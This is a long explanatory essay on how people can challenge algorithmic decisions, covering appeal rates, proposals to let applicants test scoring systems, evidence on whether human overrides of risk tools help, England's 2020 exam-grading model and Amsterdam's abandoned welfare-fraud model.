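Many people who receive a bad decision never appeal it. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. They often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and some use algorithms to help decide whether to approve it. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed between 11 and 12 percent of denials in both 2023 and 2024, and the plans fully or partly reversed just over 80 percent of the denials they reconsidered. These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

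The plan reverses about 80 percent of the denials that patients appeal, but the share of all denials that are wrong is unknown. Out of 1,000 denials, patients appeal about 115, and the plan reverses about 92. Nobody has reconsidered the other 885. The number of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 92, or about 9 percent, if all 885 were correct, to 977, or about 98 percent, if all 885 were wrong.

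The appealed cases are probably stronger than average, since doctors are more likely to do the paperwork if they think the patient has a good case. A reversal also does not always mean that the original decision was a mistake. If the doctor forgot to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the plan may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. However, some patients with excellent cases do not appeal because they are too ill, pay for the treatment themselves or accept a cheaper one.

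Estimating the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of denials. The inspector general of the US health department did this for 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated in a 2022 report that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80 percent from appeals, because the sample is from an earlier year and the standard differs slightly from the one that plans apply on appeal. It is still far lower, but it means that many people were denied treatment that should have been approved the first time.

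Some people do not appeal because they do not know that they can. In a Dutch survey, nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. Those who know about the right may rarely use it. Stewart estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people with active credit files, and that organisations in Europe receive between 2 and 5 requests for personal data a year for every 1,000 people whose data they hold. Stewart argues from these numbers that organisations could cope with stronger rights. The low rates also suggest that a right people must ask to use will leave most errors uncorrected.

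### Five ways for a challenge to fail

Stewart's five contestation failures, each of which can block a formal challenge, need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A rejection comes without a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | An applicant hears "insufficient credit history" but cannot check it | Access to evidence |
| Evidence without a forum | A platform says when it removed a post but offers no appeal | A compulsory appeal procedure |
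| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but does not update the record | A duty to correct |

The Uber drivers ran into several of these problems. Uber's messages to the three who later won did not specify what they had done, and Uber told all four that its decision was final. The court gave the three a place to contest the decision and a standard for judging it, which was meaningful human involvement, but Uber did not fully comply after they won. An explanation would have solved only the first of these problems, which is Stewart's main complaint about research and regulation that focus on opacity.

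Stewart coded 168 cases from legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, journalism and advocacy groups' lists. They cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. In the 120 cases with an outcome, challengers won 93 percent of the time if they had some access to evidence about the system, and 9 percent of the time if they had none.

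Selection could produce this gap in several ways. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the matter before it reaches a result. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Suppose that 100 strong cases always win and 100 weak ones always lose, whatever evidence the challengers see. If 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones get access, the success rate is 90 percent with access and 10 percent without. These rates are close to Stewart's, even though access has no effect on the outcomes in this example.

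The coding adds to the uncertainty. One person did all of it, and the totals differ slightly from table to table. The case list counts Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as a success with full access, although Amazon dropped it after an internal audit, not because a rejected applicant challenged it. The text describes a dispute about LinkedIn's salary estimates as a case that failed despite access, but the list counts it as one without access. The group without evidence is so small that moving one case matters.

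Stewart also compared outcomes by the quality of the explanation the organisation had given. Challengers with evidence won 94 percent of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. This fits the view that explanations are of little use unless people can check them, but four cases are too few to establish it, and the same selection effects apply.

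The one success without access came from political pressure. In 2021, California's unemployment agency locked large numbers of people out of their benefits over suspected fraud, then reversed the lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

Stewart's argument from fairness does not depend on these percentages. A case should not fail because the challenger could not get the evidence, even if most such cases would have lost anyway.

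### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes *counterfactual interrogation*, which would let affected people run the system themselves. Someone who has received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version, where she could submit up to 50 altered copies of her data and see how the score changed. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, there would be a legal presumption in her favour. With a counterfactual explanation, by contrast, the organisation chooses which change to report.

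In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, applies for a job as a senior engineer and scores 0.42 where she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. When she restores the year and changes her name to Michael Gordon, it is 0.58. Only the first change takes her past the cutoff, which would give her grounds for an appeal. The employer would then have to explain why the year matters, and it might have a good answer, so the result alone would not reverse the decision.

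In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the EEOC, a rejected woman applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The woman needed no special right to run this test, but few people would think of it, and an applicant who tried it with a bank could be accused of fraud. A legal way to run the same test would therefore be useful.

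The loan applicant could use this test too. If she deleted the false missed payment, her score would rise from 55 to 65, and she would know that the entry was worth disputing. If she had missed the payment but the software had counted it twice, deleting it would raise her score by 20 points, from 45 to 65. The lender's formula deducts only 10 points for a missed payment, so if the lender had published that weight, she could prove the fault without seeing any code. The test would not help with her complaint about the hospital, because the lender's form has no field for it.

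Stewart argues that 50 tests are too few to reconstruct a model, so companies could keep their secrets. This is plausible for a complicated model but wrong for a simple one. The invented lender's formula has three inputs, so four tests would reveal all three weights and the constant. One would use the applicant's real data, and each of the others would change a single input by one unit. A plain weighted sum of 49 inputs would take exactly 50 tests. Anyone with a right to test models like these could work out the formula, so a lender with a legitimate secret would need the kind of case-by-case balancing that the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

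The tests can also be hard to interpret. Maria's application mentions 25 years of experience, which is implausible for someone who graduated in 2011, so this inconsistency may have caused the higher score. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference, and leaves that to whoever decides the appeal. Regulators would draw up standard sets of changes, and publicly funded services would help people who do not know which changes to test.

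A company could also cheat by recognising the test version's standard queries and giving harmless answers, as some carmakers did with engines that detected emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes and compare how the system handles test queries and real ones, which an applicant at home with 50 queries could not do.

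## Whether human overrides improve decisions

Premise 6 of the practical argument is that when a human overrides the algorithm's decision, the new decision is better. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which this is obviously true. A formula uses a professor's age, field and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a high chance that he will. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should drop the prediction, because the formula has no input for broken legs and a man who has just broken his leg won't go to the cinema that night.

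Judges can learn important facts that a risk score leaves out, such as whether a charity is helping a defendant return to court. Kentucky's tool for estimating whether defendants will return treated people without a permanent address as high risk. But the manager of a charity that helps people with bail told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients do return, with the charity's help.

Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg, though. The loan applicant's hospital stay explains her missed payment, but she may still default. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed research on experts who could see a formula's prediction and depart from it. They concluded that the experts made too many exceptions. Their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected, so the experts would have done better by always following the formula.

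People can predict less accurately than a formula even when they have more information. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter on human review, describes a 1943 study in which Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 college freshmen. An equation used only the students' school rank and aptitude test scores. Counsellors also had other test results and their impressions from interviews, yet the equation did slightly better. The counsellors gave too much weight to the same two figures and made no systematic use of the rest.

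### When overrides reduce errors

Three numbers determine whether overrides reduce errors in a yes-or-no decision:

- e, the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong
- d, the share of the wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides
- f, the share of the right outputs that she overrides

With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always produces the right one, and overriding a right output always produces the wrong one. In N decisions, the reviewer fixes N × e × d errors and makes N × (1 − e) × f new ones. Her overrides therefore reduce errors only if

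e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, so e = 0.10. The reviewer overrides 40 percent of the wrong decisions (d = 0.40) and 5 percent of the right ones (f = 0.05). She corrects 40 errors but introduces 45 new ones among the 900 right decisions, so the total rises from 100 to 105. If she overrode only 3 percent of the right decisions, she would introduce 27 new errors, and the total would fall to 87.

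In the first result, the reviewer makes decisions worse even though she is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Right outputs are nine times as common, so she would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong one for her overrides to improve decisions. This threshold rises as the algorithm improves, so a reviewer who improves a mediocre algorithm's decisions can make a good algorithm's decisions worse. If only 2 percent of the outputs were wrong, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

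Transparency can change how often people reverse wrong decisions (d) or correct ones (f). If the loan officer sees a bank record that contradicts a reported missed payment, she is more likely to reverse the wrong refusal, which raises d. If she learns that a surprisingly low score reflects three recent defaults, she may leave a correct refusal alone, which lowers f. But disclosure can also lower d. People who saw a pricing model's weights corrected its worst mistakes less than people who didn't. Radiologists who saw heatmaps had a lower d and f than those who didn't.

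The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. Suppose a welfare agency's reviewer restores benefits to 40 families whom the computer had wrongly cut off, but mistakenly continues payments to 45 families who are no longer entitled to them. The reviewer has added five errors overall, but many people would approve of the exchange. To allow for this, one can multiply each side of the condition by the average harm of its errors. If wrongly losing benefits is twice as harmful as wrongly receiving them, the reviewer prevents 80 units of harm and causes 45.

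### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real overrides in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool rated each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

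A judge may override the tool only because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which doesn't show how well she can tell defendants apart. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, they compare those 800 with the 800 who have the lowest risk scores. Suppose 18 percent of the judge's 800 miss court or get arrested, and only 15.6 percent of the tool's 800 would have. The judge's choices then led to about 19 more cases of misconduct than the tool's would have, with the same number of people released.

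Nobody can observe the tool's figure directly, because some of its 800 defendants are in jail. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers could see how almost all of that group behaved. They used the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if all 800 were free.

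On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar records, so they probably did better because of how they used information that the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, they released fewer people after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious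 violent crime while awaiting trial.

The judges had received training in the scoring system and could see every factor behind each score, so a lack of transparency does not explain these results.

However, the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A reviewer who talks to people might find more genuine exceptions. The city also couldn't let only the best tenth of judges make overrides, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify that group reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, says the evidence on how the better judges use information is only suggestive, because the study covered just 62 judges.

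### Judges with other goals

Angelova and colleagues could classify overrides as good or bad because the only legal goal of bail judges in that city was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing judges have several goals, including punishment that fits the offender's blame.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, partly to divert low-risk offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, but the overall incarceration rate stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

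Age was part of the reason. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, while judges have long treated youth as grounds for leniency. After Virginia introduced the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

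Nobody can measure whether overrides help until someone decides what the decision is for. If the only aim is to prevent crime, a judge who is lenient with a high-risk 19-year-old has overridden a correct output, which counts towards f. If the sentence should also reflect how much blame a 19-year-old deserves, the output may have been wrong, and the same override counts towards d.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial, and that bail research may therefore mistake leniency for bad prediction. The concern is reasonable, but Angelova and colleagues got similar results across age groups. The downsides of detention matter too. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from a randomised trial of another bail tool. It suggests that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary,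 in which case some lenient overrides correct them.

A reviewer whose goals differ from the policymaker's can also undo a policy without overriding many decisions. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) showed on a standard dataset that overrides had a significant impact even when reviewers could change only a limited number of outputs. Explaining the algorithm to such a reviewer may not help unless she also learns what the policy is meant to achieve, and even then she may disagree with it.

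### Race and overrides

In June 2011, Kentucky's bail judges, who already had access to defendants' risk levels, began receiving recommendations not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) estimated the effect by using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as a comparison group. The share spared money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and by 9.4 points among Black defendants.

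Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants had high risk scores.

Albright's analysis suggests that the racial difference in overrides arose mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendations less often. Once Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the recommendations, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who examined one judge's overrides at a time might therefore find little bias, even though overrides across the state left Black defendants worse off. Individual judges may also interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. A researcher told The Intercept that Kentucky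 judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning sign for Black ones.

These figures come from an earlier draft because Albright's 2025 version no longer has a section on race. In the newer version, Albright focuses on why judges follow recommendations, and argues that they do so partly because they face less blame if someone they release on a tool's recommendation commits a crime.

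Overrides can also narrow racial gaps. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compares the decisions of Allegheny County's hotline workers with those the county's screening tool would have produced alone. The workers' decisions led to a considerably smaller gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. Workers said in interviews that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations. But a smaller gap does not prove that they picked the right families, because they could also narrow it by missing Black children in danger or by investigating white families without cause.

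Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, gave similar reasons for departing from a risk score. The caseworkers criticised the tool for relying too heavily on a family's history and on particular risk factors, and for lacking context. They did not object to algorithms in principle, but they rarely changed a decision to match a score.

Their criticism may often be justified, for example when a parent with several old reports on file has stopped drinking since the last one. But Sarbin's counsellors could have defended their interviews in the same way, and their predictions were still slightly worse than the equation's. To find out which overrides are sound, an agency would have to record the reason for each one and later check what happened to the family.

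### Fraud accusations in Michigan

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without staff examining the case. The state later reviewed the accusations and found that a large majority of the fully automated ones were wrong, as were nearly half of those with some human involvement.

The staff probably prevented many false accusations, although the comparison is not a clean test because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest. Even hasty human review can help a system that is wrong this often. If 80 percent of the outputs are wrong, overrides reduce errors whenever 0.8 × d is greater than 0.2 × f, where d is the share of wrong outputs that are overridden and f is the share of correct outputs that are overridden. Random overrides make d and f equal, so even they would reduce errors.

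Human involvement is therefore most likely to reduce errors in systems that an agency should not be using. In Michigan, the error rate with human involvement was still too high for accusations of fraud.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by computer, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise. People tend to trust incorrect outputs and override correct ones, and explanations often do not help.

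According to Green, an ineffective safeguard can do harm because it makes officials and the public comfortable with tools that they might otherwise reject. It also shifts blame to the people who use the tools. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the system's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators should have been more careful, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for putting the tool into use.

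Green also finds a contradiction in the ruling against Eric Loomis, which let COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it. The court upheld his sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. There is no reason to show judges scores that can never change a sentence. But if the scores can change a sentence, the court needed to establish whether they were good enough, and a judge's freedom to disagree with them does not establish that.

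Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, usually with laypeople first and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the division of work between people and the algorithm would depend on how far the agency can trust the algorithm and how much discretion the decision requires.

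| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

The bail study, published a year later, supports Green's doubts about overrides. But it compares judges with the algorithm alone, and an agency also needs to know how well its staff decided before they had the algorithm. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate even if they choose badly when to depart from it. If caseworkers using a tool do slightly worse than the tool alone but much better than they did before, the tool has still helped. The Allegheny workers often made good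 decisions despite faulty scores, which is evidence that oversight sometimes works. Green mentions them but gives more weight to studies with the opposite result. The proposal allows for such cases, since an agency with good reviewers could test them and present the results.

### What discretion is worth

Some people want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends *individual justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. An algorithm trained on past cases can only generalise, even if it has hundreds of inputs, so individual justice requires human judgement. Someone who values it enough may accept some loss of accuracy. On this view, the hospital patient is entitled to have a loan officer consider why she missed the payment, whether or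 not listening to such explanations helps officers choose better borrowers.

Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021), in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, explain that legislators often give officials discretion because they cannot foresee every situation, and because a complete set of rules would sometimes be unfair. Under administrative law, an official who has discretion but applies a uniform rule without considering the particular case may be acting unlawfully. German law permits fully automated administrative decisions only if they have a legal basis and leave no room for discretion.

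*Supervising Automated Decisions* takes a less demanding view of what it means to treat someone as an individual. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors used statistics about other patients to decide whom to treat first. The chapter argues that such decisions can still be individualised if the doctor does not ignore relevant facts about the patient, such as an older person's otherwise good health. By this standard, a lender could rely heavily on statistics and still treat the hospital patient as an individual, as long as it considered her illness if relevant to repayment.

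Green cites and accepts Binns's argument that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement, and would leave those decisions mostly or entirely to people. The two may still differ over how many extra errors individual attention justifies. The reviewer who fixes 40 errors and makes 45 adds a net five errors per thousand decisions. A supporter of individual justice could accept this so that a human considers everyone's circumstances. Green would approve a combination of human and algorithm only if it improved decisions, and names accuracy and fairness as common measures of improvement. This reviewer would fail on accuracy. Counting the extra errors in an experiment would not settle whether individual attention justifies them.

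The factual disagreement between Binns and Green is about what people do when they work with an algorithm. Binns's argument supports human review only if the reviewer really considers the individual. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, at the expense of other considerations. If this is typical, the hospital patient may get a decision from a human who hardly thinks about her illness, and she will have no benefit to offset the extra errors.

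People who decide without an algorithm may not tailor their decisions much to each case either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton found that simple decision trees with few inputs could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. Researchers could test the algorithm's effect by giving loan officers pairs of files, with and without a score, that differ only in whether a hospital letter explains the missed payment. If the letter changes fewer decisions when the officers see a score, Green's concern is justified.

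## Correcting the rule instead of the single case

A reviewer who looks at decisions one at a time can correct only the cases that reach her. Suppose the invented lender's software counts missed payments twice and wrongly refuses 900 people. If one in nine of them appeals, roughly the rate for Medicare Advantage denials, and every appeal succeeds, 100 people get their loans and 800 still don't. The software also keeps refusing new applicants for the same reason until somebody fixes it.

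Some faults do not show up in any single file. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap in the American health algorithm only by comparing thousands of patients. Similarly, a loan officer who reads one refusal after another cannot tell whether the lender turns away creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

Transparency can also expose faults like these when the organisation publishes its method and statistics about its results, and outsiders test them. Someone with authority can then change or withdraw the rule, which can help people who never appealed or suspected a mistake.

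### How England graded students without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. It directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to award grades based on teachers' assessments without letting results rise much above the previous year's.

Teachers submitted a grade for every student in every subject and ranked the students from best to worst. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' grades were too generous to use unadjusted. The share of A-levels (the exams that decide university places) with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a year. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with strict teachers would have lost out.

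Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to predict how many of each grade a school would get in each subject. The prediction came from the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams compared with previous students. The students' ranking then determined who got which grade.

Suppose the model predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds for a class of 20. The teacher has given five students an A. The top two keep it, and the next three get a B, however good their work was. If the school has never had an A* in the subject and this year's class looks similar on paper, the model will probably predict none, so even a brilliant student ranked first cannot get one.

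A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of four, so Ofqual relied more on the teachers' grades if a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject. This favoured subjects and schools with small classes. When Ofqual tested the rule on data from 2019, the rule raised the share of A* grades by 12.8 percentage points in classical Greek and 7.8 points in Latin, but by only 0.57 points across all A-levels.

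### What appeals could and could not fix

Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020), sent to schools in July, explained the planned appeals. A school could appeal a student's grade if it believed the process had been applied wrongly. Ofqual was also preparing guidance on when an exam board might accept that a school's past results were poor evidence about its current students. Students could not challenge the grade or rank their teachers had given them, because Ofqual thought nobody could judge them better. A school could not argue that its results had been improving and would have improved again.

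Ofqual knew that the model would produce some strange results, especially for strong students at schools with weak records, and counted on appeals to correct them. Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, put the share of affected grades at about 0.2 percent. Out of the roughly 730,000 A-level results in Ofqual's 2019 data, that would be around 1,500 grades, which might have been handled through appeals.

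Appeals could not correct the advantage for small classes. A student at a large college might get a B in Latin although her teacher had given her an A, while a student at a private school with four Latin students kept his teacher's A. If the exam board had followed the method correctly and the college's past results were typical, she would have no grounds for an appeal. Taylor acknowledged that Ofqual had known about the advantage, which helped private schools in particular, and had found no solution.

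### Four days in August

The House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual on 7 July to publish the model immediately so that the public could scrutinise it, according to the website of the committee's chair, Robert Halfon. Ofqual released a film and a factsheet about its approach, but held back the precise details until A-level results day, 13 August. It said schools could otherwise work out their results early.

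Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that the process lowered almost 40 percent of the teachers' assessments by at least one grade. The day after the results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the models used across the UK. Public protest grew, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. Students received their teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* quotes the education secretary as saying the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

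The withdrawal changed the result for everyone whose grade the model had lowered, whether or not they had complained. The published method's contribution is less clear. Schools were free to tell students their teachers' grades after results day, and a student who learned that her teacher had given her an A and the model a C could be angry without reading the 319-page report. The report did help people explain why the model had lowered grades. Publishing it in July would have given statisticians five weeks to object before any student lost a university place.

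Ofqual had checked whether the gaps between groups of students widened and found that they had not, so its own statistics would not have revealed the problem. Taylor said that students with top grades in disadvantaged areas did relatively better under the model than under their teachers' grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) notes that regulators did little human checking of individual results before releasing them, and says that concern about students whose grades differed greatly from their teachers' predictions was foreseeable. Examining a sample of such cases in July could have revealed problems that did not show up in the averages.

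The withdrawal did not necessarily make the grades more accurate either. It brought back the generous marking and the differences between teachers that the model was meant to remove. Taylor thought a better algorithm would not have made the results significantly more acceptable, because students had lost the chance to prove themselves in an exam. The four countries of the UK used different models, but all ended up reissuing grades based on what schools had submitted.

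### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had more time and tested its model before relying on it. When people in the city apply for welfare, a caseworker decides which applications look wrong enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. From 2019, the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

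Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so people can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

The model's design was therefore unusually open, but reading the list of inputs would not have shown whom it treated unfairly. To find out, the city ran it on real applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

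| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, since flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. Both can be true because the staff who checked the applications judged that a larger share of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation (about 60 percent, compared with 47 percent, judging by the figures in the table). Those judgements may have been biased, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

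The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the model became more biased against full-time parents, a bias the city had not tested for.

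### Why the city stopped

In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the city carried out more investigations than before, but each was barely more likely to find something wrong.

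openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a kinder account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its figures, so its less favourable account is easier to check. But "inconclusive" may be fair on the question of bias, since the model flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants and a difference of 22 percent could partly be due to chance.

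Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. He later told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The project manager had wanted another year to improve the model.

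Journalists had requested the code in January 2023, and the city handed it over at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists' findings appeared in 2025, long after the project ended, so they cannot have caused the decision, but the prospect of criticism may have. That prospect was greater because the city had made the project so easy to inspect.

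Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Stopping a bad algorithm helps people only if what replaces it is better, and the city tested the algorithm much more thoroughly than the caseworkers.

### Error rates as a trigger for disclosure

Amsterdam volunteered its results, but many organisations would not. For important decisions, Cofone and Strandburg propose requiring organisations to publish an *error profile*, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake, overall and for different groups. Organisations would also have to publish how their decisions are distributed across groups.

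The kind of mistake matters because two groups can have the same overall error rate and still fare very differently. Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 500 in each would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, but refused | 150 | 50 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 50 | 150 |
| Total errors | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Loans granted | 400 | 600 |

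A lender might misjudge 20 percent of the people in each of two equally creditworthy groups, yet refuse 30 percent of the good borrowers in group A and only 10 percent of those in group B. Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern *disparate asymmetry*. They cite COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, which had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants but more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

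Under their proposal, a table like this would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, but would not prove that the lender had done anything illegal. The lender could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. If it failed, a regulator could order it to reveal more, such as its data sources or inputs, or to show the model itself to an oversight body.

A table of errors is a good first disclosure because it reveals little about the lender's formula. An applicant who reads that the lender wrongly refuses 30 percent of good borrowers in group A still does not know what to change or fake to get a loan, and a competitor cannot reconstruct the formula from the table. The usual objections to disclosure, that it helps applicants game the system and exposes trade secrets, therefore hardly apply. The table can also help to test those objections. If it shows that the lender already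 approves many people who do not repay, the lender's concern that applicants might trick it into approving a few more is not very convincing.

Sometimes a system is right to make one kind of mistake more often than another. If wrongly denying food stamps does more harm than wrongly granting them, a good system might wrongly grant them more often. In other cases, the imbalance merely suits the organisation. An employer with far more good candidates than jobs loses little by wrongly rejecting some, and may not notice or care if most of those are women.

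Correcting a rule requires knowing which decisions were wrong, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating errors from test data or from a closer review of a sample. They would treat an organisation's inability to produce any estimate as a warning sign. This is reasonable, but an estimate can reflect the prejudices of whoever judges the sample, as Amsterdam's may have done.

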